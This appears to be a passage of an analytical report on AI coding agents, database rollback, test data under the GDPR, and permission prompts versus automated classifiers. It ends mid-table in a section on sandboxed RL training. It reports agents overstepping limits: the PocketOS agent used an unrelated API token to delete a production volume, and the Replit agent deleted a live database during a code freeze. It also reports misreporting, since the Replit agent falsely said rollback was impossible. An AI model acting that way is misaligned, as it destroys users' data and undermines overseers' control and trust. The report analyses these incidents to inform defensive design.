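| Repair only the wrong prices | 0 | 0 | €0 |

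More frequent snapshots can save the 140 orders from before the mistake, but not the 60 from after it. Only noticing the mistake sooner would reduce those 60. The card charges for the lost orders also remain.

Replacing the live database with a tested copy causes the same loss. Neon says some of its largest customers publish new versions this way, but warns that it works best when nobody is writing to production or when the shop can discard or reconcile those writes. The size of the loss depends more on when the copy last received live data than on when its last snapshot was taken. If the development database last received live data five days ago, publishing it would remove 2,400 orders from the live shop. The shop could still copy them back from the "(old)" branch that Neon keeps.

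Selective repair avoids most of this loss. Dolt can undo one old commit through a three-way merge, as its code documentation on pkg.go.dev explains. It uses the state just after the mistake as the common ancestor and merges the current state with the state just before the mistake. Suppose the agent also cut the price of a kettle from €30 to €3, and the owner has already changed it to €32 by hand:

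| | Just after the mistake | Now | Just before the mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot price | €4 | €4 | €40 | €40 |
| 60 new orders | Absent | Present | Absent | Kept |
| Kettle price | €3 | €32 | €30 | Conflict |

The function stops with an error if it finds a conflict, so the owner would have to deal with the kettle separately. On Neon, the owner can restore the earlier state to a separate branch and copy only the teapot's price back to the live database.

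Selective repair only works if someone knows which changes were wrong, and it doesn't correct their consequences. Some of the 60 orders may be for €4 teapots, and the shop has to honour or cancel each of those. If a nightly job has already used those orders to calculate loyalty tiers, it has to run again.

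## Production credentials and customer data in test environments: PocketOS and Digi

A live database can be repaired only if a good copy of the data still exists. In April 2026, a coding agent working on a copy in a test environment found a key to the live database of PocketOS, a small company, and deleted that database. For about two days, the company believed that its recent backups were gone too. Companies also get into trouble by copying real customer data into a test environment and leaving it there. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, did this, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

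### A staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its database ran on Railway, a hosting company that keeps a database's files on a virtual disk called a volume. PocketOS's founder described the deletion on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, this is what happened on Friday 24 April:

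1. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway API token, a password that lets a program give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
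4. It sent Railway one web request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and a volume's ID. The volume held the production database.
5. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
6. The backups that Railway kept on the same volume disappeared with it.

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it, which let the rental companies work again but without any reservations or sign-ups from those three months. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. These records were outside the recovery boundary, so they survived but no longer matched the restored database. For example, Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed.

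### Was it a 30-hour outage?

Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. This figure excludes most of the wait, because Crane had publicly alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

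In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost no data permanently, though the only evidence is what Crane and Railway have said. Neither explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with the bookings it had rebuilt over the weekend.

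OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage. The number probably comes from Crane's post, but Crane wrote that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was already running on the old backup. Its recent data was missing for about two days, and Crane doesn't say how long the software was completely down.

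### Where Crane and Railway disagree

| Subject | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token has full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account |
| The deletion | Railway asked for no confirmation | The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but this older part of the API didn't |
| The backups | Railway stored them on the deleted volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |

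Crane is the only source for most of what happened before the deletion, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's purpose. Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine and that the request deleted a production volume. It also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but it may know this only from Crane.

Crane accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails that failed to stop a destructive command. Tom's Hardware saw no statement from Cursor or Anthropic that week, and ABC News had asked both for comment. Without Cursor's logs, outsiders can't tell whether the guardrails were switched on or why they didn't stop the request.

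Crane also published the explanation that the agent wrote at his request. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This fits the other facts but is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of an earlier action that may not reflect what produced it. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it doesn't cover a web request to a hosting company.

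Crane stressed that he was paying for the best model on the market, but Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in the middle of that month, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. A newer model might not have helped. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

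### Why the staging environment gave no protection

A credential works the same way wherever someone uses it, even if the staging environment has its own data. Railway received a valid token and the ID of a real volume. Nothing in the request showed that it came from a staging task, and customers' deployment scripts regularly send Railway similar requests.

The online shop could have the same problem if the owner's laptop holds a hosting token in an old deployment script. Claude Code may copy such a secret into an agent's worktree if the owner has listed the file that contains it in .worktreeinclude.

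### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A scoped token allows only certain actions or access to certain resources. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything the user can access, a workspace token to one team's projects, and a project token to one project or just one of its environments. OAuth lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make these differences clear.

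Workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, which might not have been enough here. If Crane needed to manage domains for PocketOS's live service, even a project token would have had to cover production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented the deletion. Crane asks for tokens that can be limited by operation in this way, as well as by environment and resource.

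The agent found a long-lived token on disk. Railway also has a server for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens, which stop working after a set time, such as an hour. The server issues them after the user logs in through a browser, and it leaves none on disk. The user chooses which projects the tool can reach.

An agent can still misuse a tool that this server permits, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The agent can also ignore the server and look for an old token elsewhere on the machine, so the owner has to delete old tokens as well.

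### Keeping the token outside the sandbox

In the PocketOS case, the token was in a file the agent could read. An operator can instead keep the token outside the sandbox, in a proxy that adds it to the agent's requests. E2B and Claude Code's cloud sessions do this for some services.

The proxy also has to check what each request does. A proxy that added the token to every request would still have let the agent delete the volume. PocketOS needed one that accepted domain changes and refused `volumeDelete`. A network allowlist couldn't have allowed one and blocked the other, because Railway's API receives both commands at the same web address.

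The proxy could also hold some requests until a person approves them. Crane suggests asking for approval by text message or email. He also suggests confirming by typing the volume's name, but this would be weaker, because an agent that can look up a volume's ID can probably look up its name too.

### A deletion that takes 48 hours

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes how Railway delays deleting a volume. When someone deletes one, a background program calculates when the deletion is due, marks the volume as scheduled for deletion and waits, and the user can cancel until then. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions made through its API and to the backups.

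The delay before Railway deletes a volume can be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a Railway user reports repeating the delete command because the volume still appeared in Railway's list. Railway replied that the deletion was already queued and that it had emailed a link for cancelling it. An agent could also assume the command had failed and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

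The delay also doesn't protect against data being deleted from within the database. An agent with the database's own password could empty every table without deleting the volume, so Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes would not apply.

### Backups that the same token can't delete

A backup is under separate authority if the credential that can delete the data gives no control over the backup. Storing a backup in another country doesn't protect it from a token that has permission to delete it. The shop could copy its database every night to a second cloud account and keep that account's login off any machine an agent uses.

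Crane's token could not access Railway's disaster backups, but neither could Crane, so PocketOS had to wait for Railway. PocketOS could have started restoring its data on Friday if it had kept a backup in a second account of its own.

These safeguards would have changed the PocketOS case in different ways:

| Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Token for domain changes only | Railway refuses the deletion |
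| Token for one environment | Railway refuses the deletion only if the token excludes production |
| Token that expires after an hour | Railway refuses the deletion unless the token is new |
| Proxy that holds the token and checks commands | The agent finds no token, and the proxy refuses the deletion |
| Approval by text message | The deletion waits for Crane |
| 48-hour delay | Crane cancels the deletion |
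| Recent backup in a separate account | The deletion succeeds, but PocketOS restores most of its data itself |

A narrow token is the most precise of these safeguards, but someone has to choose the right limits for every token. Delaying deletions works even when nobody has done that, and Crane noticed the deletion well within 48 hours.

### The test database that Digi forgot

In April 2018, after a server fault, Digi created a test database and copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into it. It left the database in place for nearly 18 months. In September 2019, an ethical hacker, who looks for security holes to report them, gained access to the data of about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the hole, deleted the database and reported the breach.

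Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that Digi had broken two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), purpose limitation and storage limitation. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the two principles. The Court answered in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

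The first question was whether purpose limitation allows a company to store customer data in a second database for testing. Under this principle, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The Court held that copying the data into a new database counts as further processing. If the new purpose differs from the original one, and neither consent nor a specific law covers it, five factors help to decide whether the two are compatible:

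- the link between the two purposes
- the context, especially the company's relationship with its customers
- the nature of the data, such as whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the customers
- the safeguards, such as encryption

Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. The Court saw a specific link between that purpose and the tests, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had paid for. Customers could also reasonably expect such tests. Purpose limitation therefore doesn't forbid a test database if its purpose is compatible with the original one. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

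On the second question, the Court held that the principle of storage limitation doesn't allow a company to keep such a database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. The company must be able to demonstrate that it kept the data no longer than that. Digi said it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the Court considered that irrelevant.

The Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage limitation, according to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. In June 2023, the authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints, about €208,000. The new fine reflected both the late deletion and poor security, including a vulnerability that had been known for nine years.

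### Would an agent's database branch pass the same test?

The Court didn't consider copy-on-write branches or AI agents, so what follows applies its reasoning and is not settled law. An ordinary Neon branch gives access to all the data in its parent. If the shop's owner opens one for the loyalty-tier agent, the agent can read every customer's record.

Letting an agent work on a branch of the customer table would probably count as processing under the GDPR, even if the owner argued that a new branch isn't a second database because it stores no rows of its own at first. Besides storage, the GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving data, using it and making it available, and the agent can't work on the table without doing some of these.

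Whether the purpose is compatible depends on the task. Fixing a checkout fault is close to what Digi did, because the fault stops the shop from serving its customers. Adding a loyalty tier is harder to justify, since the shop can fill orders without one. If Neon automatically creates a branch for a pull request that only changes a button's colour, including customer data in that branch would be even harder to justify, because the task doesn't need it.

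The agent also changes the assessment of safeguards, because it normally sends the customer records it reads to the company that runs the language model. A court might therefore ask what that company may do with the records, how long it keeps them, and whether the agent could send them anywhere else.

The ruling on storage is the easiest part to apply. The owner should delete the branch when the tests are finished, and forgetting is no excuse. A preview branch kept for six months after its pull request closes would be hard to defend. Neon's *Changelog* describes automatic branch deletion as on by default, which would help with forgotten branches, but a default expiry date isn't evidence that the tests needed the branch for that long.

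Customer data may also remain in the agent's conversation, the test logs and any sandbox snapshots after the branch is deleted. Safeguards against accidental deletion keep personal data for longer too. A fixed 48-hour delay before deletion would be easier to justify than an "(old)" branch that nobody ever deletes.

Some official advice is stricter than the ruling. *Personal Data Breaches*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidelines for EU institutions that say testers should avoid using real personal data. It also tells companies that use real data in test environments to assess the risks exactly as they would in production.

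### Masking the customer table

Masking replaces sensitive values in a copy with less revealing ones. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a test version of its masking feature, which uses the open-source extension PostgreSQL Anonymizer. The owner writes a rule for each sensitive column, and Neon applies the rules when it creates or updates a branch. A rule can replace a name with an invented one, hide part of a phone number, change a salary by up to 10 per cent or turn an age of 54 into the range 50 to 59.

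Neon uses static masking, which permanently rewrites the data on the branch. The agent therefore can't recover the originals by getting a more powerful database login on the same branch. But masking every customer's email address changes every page of the customer table, so copy-on-write saves little storage for that table.

Masking can also hide the problems that the owner wants to find:

- If the shop has duplicate accounts with the same email address, replacing each address with a random one makes the duplicates disappear. A migration that requires unique addresses then passes on the branch and fails on the live database.
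- If a rule changes each customer's total spending by up to 10 per cent, anyone who has spent between about €455 and €555 may end up on the wrong side of the €500 threshold for gold.
- Invented names may be shorter and simpler than real ones, so the agent may not notice that a long name breaks the account page.

The owner can also miss a column that needs masking. PostgreSQL Anonymizer includes functions that flag likely columns, but a check based on column names could miss phone numbers that staff have typed into a "notes" field.

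When a team masks a branch with the extension itself, resetting the branch from its parent replaces the masked data, according to Neon. If the parent is the production database, the real names return until someone masks them again. Masking also depends on narrow credentials, because an agent with a Neon key for the whole project could create a new, unmasked branch of production.

Databricks' Lakebase has similar branches. Databricks says that resetting a branch brings in the parent's latest data, so a team that masks a branch by hand should expect the same problem.

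### Masked data may still be personal data

Masked data can still fall under the GDPR. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) explains that data is pseudonymised, and remains personal, if someone can still link it to a person by using additional information. The EDPB (European Data Protection Board) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. If the shop hides names but keeps the real customer numbers, it can look up each person in the live database, so the duty to delete the branch after the tests would still apply.

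Pseudonymisation still helps, because it is one of the safeguards that can make testing compatible with the purpose the data was collected for. In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. According to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. A list of orders without names can still fail this test if one customer's purchases are unusual enough.

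### Invented rows and empty tables

Synthetic data consists of invented records that resemble real ones. A script can generate 10,000 customers with plausible names and orders, but the data will include only the problems the script's author thought of. A model trained on the real records can imitate them more closely, but EM360Tech warns that the model may leak fragments of the original data.

Neon's *Schema-only branches* describes a feature, also still in testing, that copies the structure of the tables without any rows. Each schema-only branch is an independent root branch, so a reset can't bring in customer data from a parent. An agent can use the branch to check that a migration's commands are valid and that the application starts. But it can't use the branch to find problems that depend on live data, such as 4,000 accounts that lack a country or a migration that would lock the live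 table for ten minutes.

| Copy | Customer data | What a test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full branch | All of it | Problems caused by live traffic |
| Masked branch | Some, in most cases | Duplicates, exact amounts and unusual values that masking changed |
| Synthetic data | Usually none | Problems that its author didn't foresee |
| Schema-only branch | None | Any problem that depends on the rows |

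Full branches are popular because they save work. In Neon's *Instant branches*, a customer says his company tests on "a perfect copy of production data" instead of spending effort on a synthetic dataset. When an agent does the work, the shop could use a full branch only for the last step. The agent would develop the loyalty tier on a schema-only branch with synthetic customers. A script that the agent can't change would then run the finished migration on a full branch, report whether it worked and how long it took, and delete the branch. The script should remove customer details from error messages before passing them on, because PostgreSQL sometimes prints the whole row that caused an error.

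## The Replit deletion and whether rollback justifies wider permissions

PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company had kept a copy that nobody at PocketOS could access. Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building applications, had also deleted a live database. The Replit user could restore the data himself, but the agent told him he couldn't. Several companies argue that agents need fewer approvals when their mistakes can be contained or undone. The Replit case is a good test of that argument because the rollback worked, but the user nearly didn't use it.

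### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it on social media. Fortune gives this account, based largely on the posts:

1. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system.
2. The agent ran commands that nobody had authorised and deleted the live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.
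3. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries came back empty, and that it had broken an instruction to wait for human approval.
4. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.
5. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

The remark about panic, like the explanation that PocketOS's agent wrote, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A user who believed the false statement about rollback might have spent days rebuilding the records, or given up. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The product itself therefore needs to show users what they can restore, for instance in a list of checkpoints, so that they don't have to rely on the agent that caused the damage.

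The freeze was apparently an instruction rather than a technical lock, since the agent's commands went through. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this "should never be possible".

### What Replit changed

Masad announced three changes: separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation when it was still in beta. Users could try out changes to their tables on a development database before touching live data. (The article also says that Lemkin had no rollback, which doesn't fit his recovery of the data.)

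Replit now separates the two databases when a user first publishes an application, by creating a production database with the same table layout as the development one. It copies the development data only if the user asks, because that data may include test accounts. From then on, the published application uses the production database and the editor uses the development one, so the agent's later changes in the editor don't directly alter live data.

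This separation is a better remedy for Lemkin's problem than rollback. If the agent empties the development database, customers notice nothing and nobody has to roll back the live application. But the separation doesn't yet cover every application. Replit has a help page for users whose published application may still share a development database with the application it was copied from. To check, they have to compare the two applications' database addresses themselves.

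Rollback on Replit has relied on Neon's database branches, with a history that typically goes back up to seven days. According to Neon, when a user previews an old checkpoint, Replit creates a Neon branch from that exact time and loads the matching Git commit. The user can then check that it is the right checkpoint before replacing anything. Replit is now moving development databases from Neon to another system, Helium.

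### How makers get from undo to fewer approvals

An approval prompt is meant to prevent a serious mistake. If the operator can contain the mistake or easily undo it, the interruptions do more harm than the prompt prevents, so the agent may as well go ahead without asking.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes this case for sandboxing in Claude Code. Claude can "work more freely" inside set boundaries, and sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. At Cursor, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents "run freely" and stop 40 per cent less often than others. About a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The 84 and 40 per cent figures aren't comparable because Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops. Neither company explains how it measured them.

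Docker goes further in its advertising, inviting users to run agents in "YOLO mode", step away and return to an open pull request. Another heading reads, "You Stop Worrying About Damage". Cline says much the same about its checkpoints.

These statements mix two different protections. A sandbox limits where an agent can act, while rollback undoes what it has done there. Anthropic's and Cursor's figures measure only the effect of sandboxes, and in both products the agent still has to ask before it leaves the sandbox. On Cursor, it most often asks for internet access. The careful version of the argument therefore removes approvals inside the sandbox but keeps them for leaving it, a condition that Docker's promise about damage omits.

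In an academic version of this argument, Ang and colleagues define the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs. The benefits build up slowly over many successful tasks, but a single failure can be sudden, catastrophic and hard to reverse. People deciding whether to use agents therefore look at the worst case, and better average performance won't persuade them. The environment has to limit the worst case, for example through branches and rollback.

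That reasoning is sound if the limit covers every kind of damage. If one kind gets past it, the worst case is as bad as before, and the agent has more chances to cause it. The argument therefore depends on four conditions.

### Can the rollback reach the damage?

Lemkin's agent deleted database rows that could be restored. If it had sent a wrong message to the 1,200 executives, restoring the database would only have removed the record of the mailing. Ang and colleagues say that outside services would have to offer versions of their own data, or the agent would have to work with a simulation of those services.

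Leaks are also out of reach. Even inside the boundary, Wu and colleagues found that most checkpoints leave out something the agent needs.

### Will anyone notice in time?

Lemkin learned of the deletion almost at once, but wrong data is harder to notice than missing data. Suppose the loyalty-tier agent puts some of the online shop's customers in the wrong tier on the first of the month, and the owner notices only when the monthly figures come in. If the database keeps seven days of history, the correct version can no longer be restored by then.

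A late rollback is expensive even while the history lasts. At the shop's usual 20 orders an hour, going back seven days would remove 3,360 orders worth €168,000. Repairing only the tiers would keep those orders, but it has to be done carefully by hand.

### Can the agent delete the snapshots?

The deletion at PocketOS also erased the backups stored on the same volume. Landgraf and Soto (2025) demonstrate a safer arrangement in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*. The platform takes the snapshots and requests any restore. The agent only has to change the application and its data, so it doesn't need a key to Neon's controls.

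They also suggest that a platform could let its agents create checkpoints themselves. This is convenient, but a key that lets an agent create snapshots may also let it delete them, so the operator should check the key's other permissions.

On a programmer's own computer, the snapshot is often a Git commit in the folder where the agent works. The rules that Betts and colleagues published for Cursor's macOS sandbox stop the agent from changing Git's configuration and hooks. None of those rules covers the stored commits, so a copy of the repository on another machine is still worth keeping.

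### Do people grow careless?

People who feel better protected may take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The idea is best known from road safety, where researchers have long argued about whether drivers with better brakes drive faster. A user who can roll back an agent's changes might likewise read fewer of them, or connect the agent to production sooner.

The figures from Anthropic and Cursor show how supervision changes with experience, but they can't show whether rollback itself makes people careless, because they don't come from a controlled comparison. A direct test would give rollback to some users and not others, then compare what each group lets its agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent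 by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch, but step in only when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Unlike approving actions in advance, watching also can't stop a deletion like PocketOS's, which took nine seconds.

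People can give up safeguards for convenience even when they understand them. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepts that there are "really good reasons" for separate databases, but finds them annoying and asks how to go back. Another suggests connecting the live application to the development database, which would restore the arrangement Lemkin had. One thread proves little about users in general, but it shows how easily someone can remove the protection.

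### From €199 to €20,800 a day

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose an agent makes N errors a day. An error that the operator can roll back costs €10, an irreversible one costs €1,000, and p is the share that is irreversible. The daily cost is then:

N × [10 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p]

| Situation | Errors a day | Irreversible | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 10 | 100% | €10,000 |
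| Rollback, same permissions | 10 | 1% | €199 |
| Rollback, wider permissions everywhere | 100 | 20% | €20,800 |
| Rollback, wider permissions only inside the boundary | 100 | 0.1% | €1,099 |

In the second row, 9.9 errors at €10 each cost €99 and 0.1 errors at €1,000 each cost €100, for a total of €199. Rollback saves 98 per cent of the original cost.

In the third row, the operator has used that saving as a reason to let the agent send emails and make payments without asking. The 80 reversible errors cost only €800, but the 20 irreversible ones cost €20,000. The shop now loses more than twice as much as it did without rollback.

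The last row also has 100 errors, but the 90 extra ones all happen in disposable copies. The agent causes one irreversible error every ten days, as in the second row, and the total stays low. So rollback is a good reason to widen permissions in the copy, but not elsewhere.

The size of the loss depends mostly on the share of errors that are irreversible. With rollback and 100 errors a day, the shop still loses less than the original €10,000 as long as fewer than one error in eleven is irreversible. If the share stayed at 1 per cent, the agent could make about 500 errors a day before the shop was worse off than without rollback.

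All these inputs are invented, including the tenfold rise in errors. The calculation also leaves out the value of the agent's work. If the wider permissions brought in more than €20,601 of extra value a day, the third row would still be better than the second. But €1,000 is a low estimate for the cost of an irreversible error, since permanently losing three months of bookings would have cost PocketOS's customers far more.

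### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If these calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, so many coding tasks have none and many customer service tasks have several.

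The 0.8 per cent figure is rough for other reasons too. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the sample gives extra weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

About 80 per cent of the calls in the sample came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and Anthropic regards this as an upper limit. Irreversible actions may be rare partly because operators don't allow them. They could become more common if operators treat their rarity as a reason to lift the restrictions.

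The tools available to agents suggest how far it might rise. Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of 536 tools, or 21 per cent, as irreversible. An agent that used all 536 equally often would be close to the 20 per cent in the third row of the table. But both figures describe actions or tools, so neither directly gives the share of errors that are irreversible.

### Prompts that people approve unread

Defenders of wider permissions can reasonably reply that this calculation assumes approvals prevent errors, and often they don't. If people click "yes" without reading, an operator loses very little protection by removing the prompts, and confining the agent to a copy of the system may be safer than relying on those approvals.

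Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Most permission prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

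The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner with a real customer table. They didn't know what the study measured, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if owners caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

In the invented example, prompts that caught 13.6 per cent of ten errors would save €1,360 a day without rollback, while rollback saves €9,801. If an operator has to choose between the two for work inside a copy, rollback is much the better choice.

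In auto mode, however, Anthropic replaced the prompts with a classifier rather than with rollback. This second program checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026.

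The same rates can be applied to the 20 irreversible errors in the third row of the table, if a blocked error costs nothing:

| Check on irreversible actions | Errors that get through | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | €20,800 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 17.3 | €18,080 |
| A classifier that catches 89% | 2.2 | €3,000 |

Real errors are often harder to spot than the commands in the experiment. A refund of €500 instead of €50 looks ordinary, so both checks would probably do worse. Even on these figures, the shop pays more with the classifier than it would by widening permissions only inside the copy.

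Results from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

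The same data suggest that people do read approval requests when they are rare and important enough. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions, though some of the plan rejections are surely matters of taste. With rollback in place, an operator can remove the hundred prompts about file edits and keep the one about sending 300 emails.

### Singapore's framework

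Singapore's government gives similar advice. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls its January 2026 guidance for organisations that use agents the first of its kind in the world. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent can do. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email to outsiders. Changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, may also be hard to reverse.

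The framework recommends human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It doesn't treat reversibility as sufficient, because organisations must also consider factors such as whether the agent can read sensitive data, which it could then leak. IMDA warns that constant approvals make people inattentive, and advises organisations to audit their reviewers. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA prefers approvals enforced by the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction of this kind.

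One company in the framework ties an agent's freedom directly to reversibility. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Reversible? | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fully | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user who made the request confirms |
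| 30% | Partly | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Hardly | Production releases, security changes | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the labels need to be applied carefully. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible and changes to permissions as hardly reversible, although granting access is a change to someone's permissions. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if the person has already read a salary list.

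Dayos also audits a selection of the automated requests every two weeks. That interval works for a password, which the company can reset at any time, but on a system that keeps seven days of history, it would be too long for an error that only a snapshot can undo.

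## Training in sandboxes that reset, and tests that reached live systems

Disposable copies also influence how agents behave, because developers train agents in them. A training sandbox usually disappears as soon as an attempt ends, along with any damage, so the agent's score leaves out harm that would appear only later or only to other people. Developers can respond by running finished agents in the same kind of sandbox, or by training them on state that lasts. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

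### One snapshot, many attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding agent, the score often depends on whether the project's tests pass. *DeltaBox* describes how a common method called GRPO uses sandboxes:

1. The system prepares one sandbox with the project, its packages and any programs that should already be running.
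2. It makes dozens of copies, sometimes a few hundred.
3. The agent works on the same task in every copy, and no attempt affects another.
4. A program scores the finished attempts.
5. The system deletes the copies, and training updates the model.

All of this happens again at every training step, so fast snapshots matter a lot. The identical starting state also makes it fair to compare attempts, because a higher score must come from what the agent did rather than from an easier starting position.

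### A locked table that costs nothing

GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If Rᵢ is the score of attempt i and there are N attempts, the attempt's advantage is:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which doesn't change the sign.) Let Cᵢ be the harm that an attempt would do to other people afterwards. The online shop's owner cares about Rᵢ − Cᵢ, but the formula doesn't include Cᵢ.

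Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a rounding error on the shop's checkout page. The first two make the same fix, but in the second the agent also opens a database session, locks the orders table so that nothing changes while it studies old orders, and leaves the session open. The other two attempts fail to fix the error. The tests check only the checkout's arithmetic and don't use the orders table.

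| Attempt | Error fixed | Table left locked | Score | Advantage | Advantage if the lock cost 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
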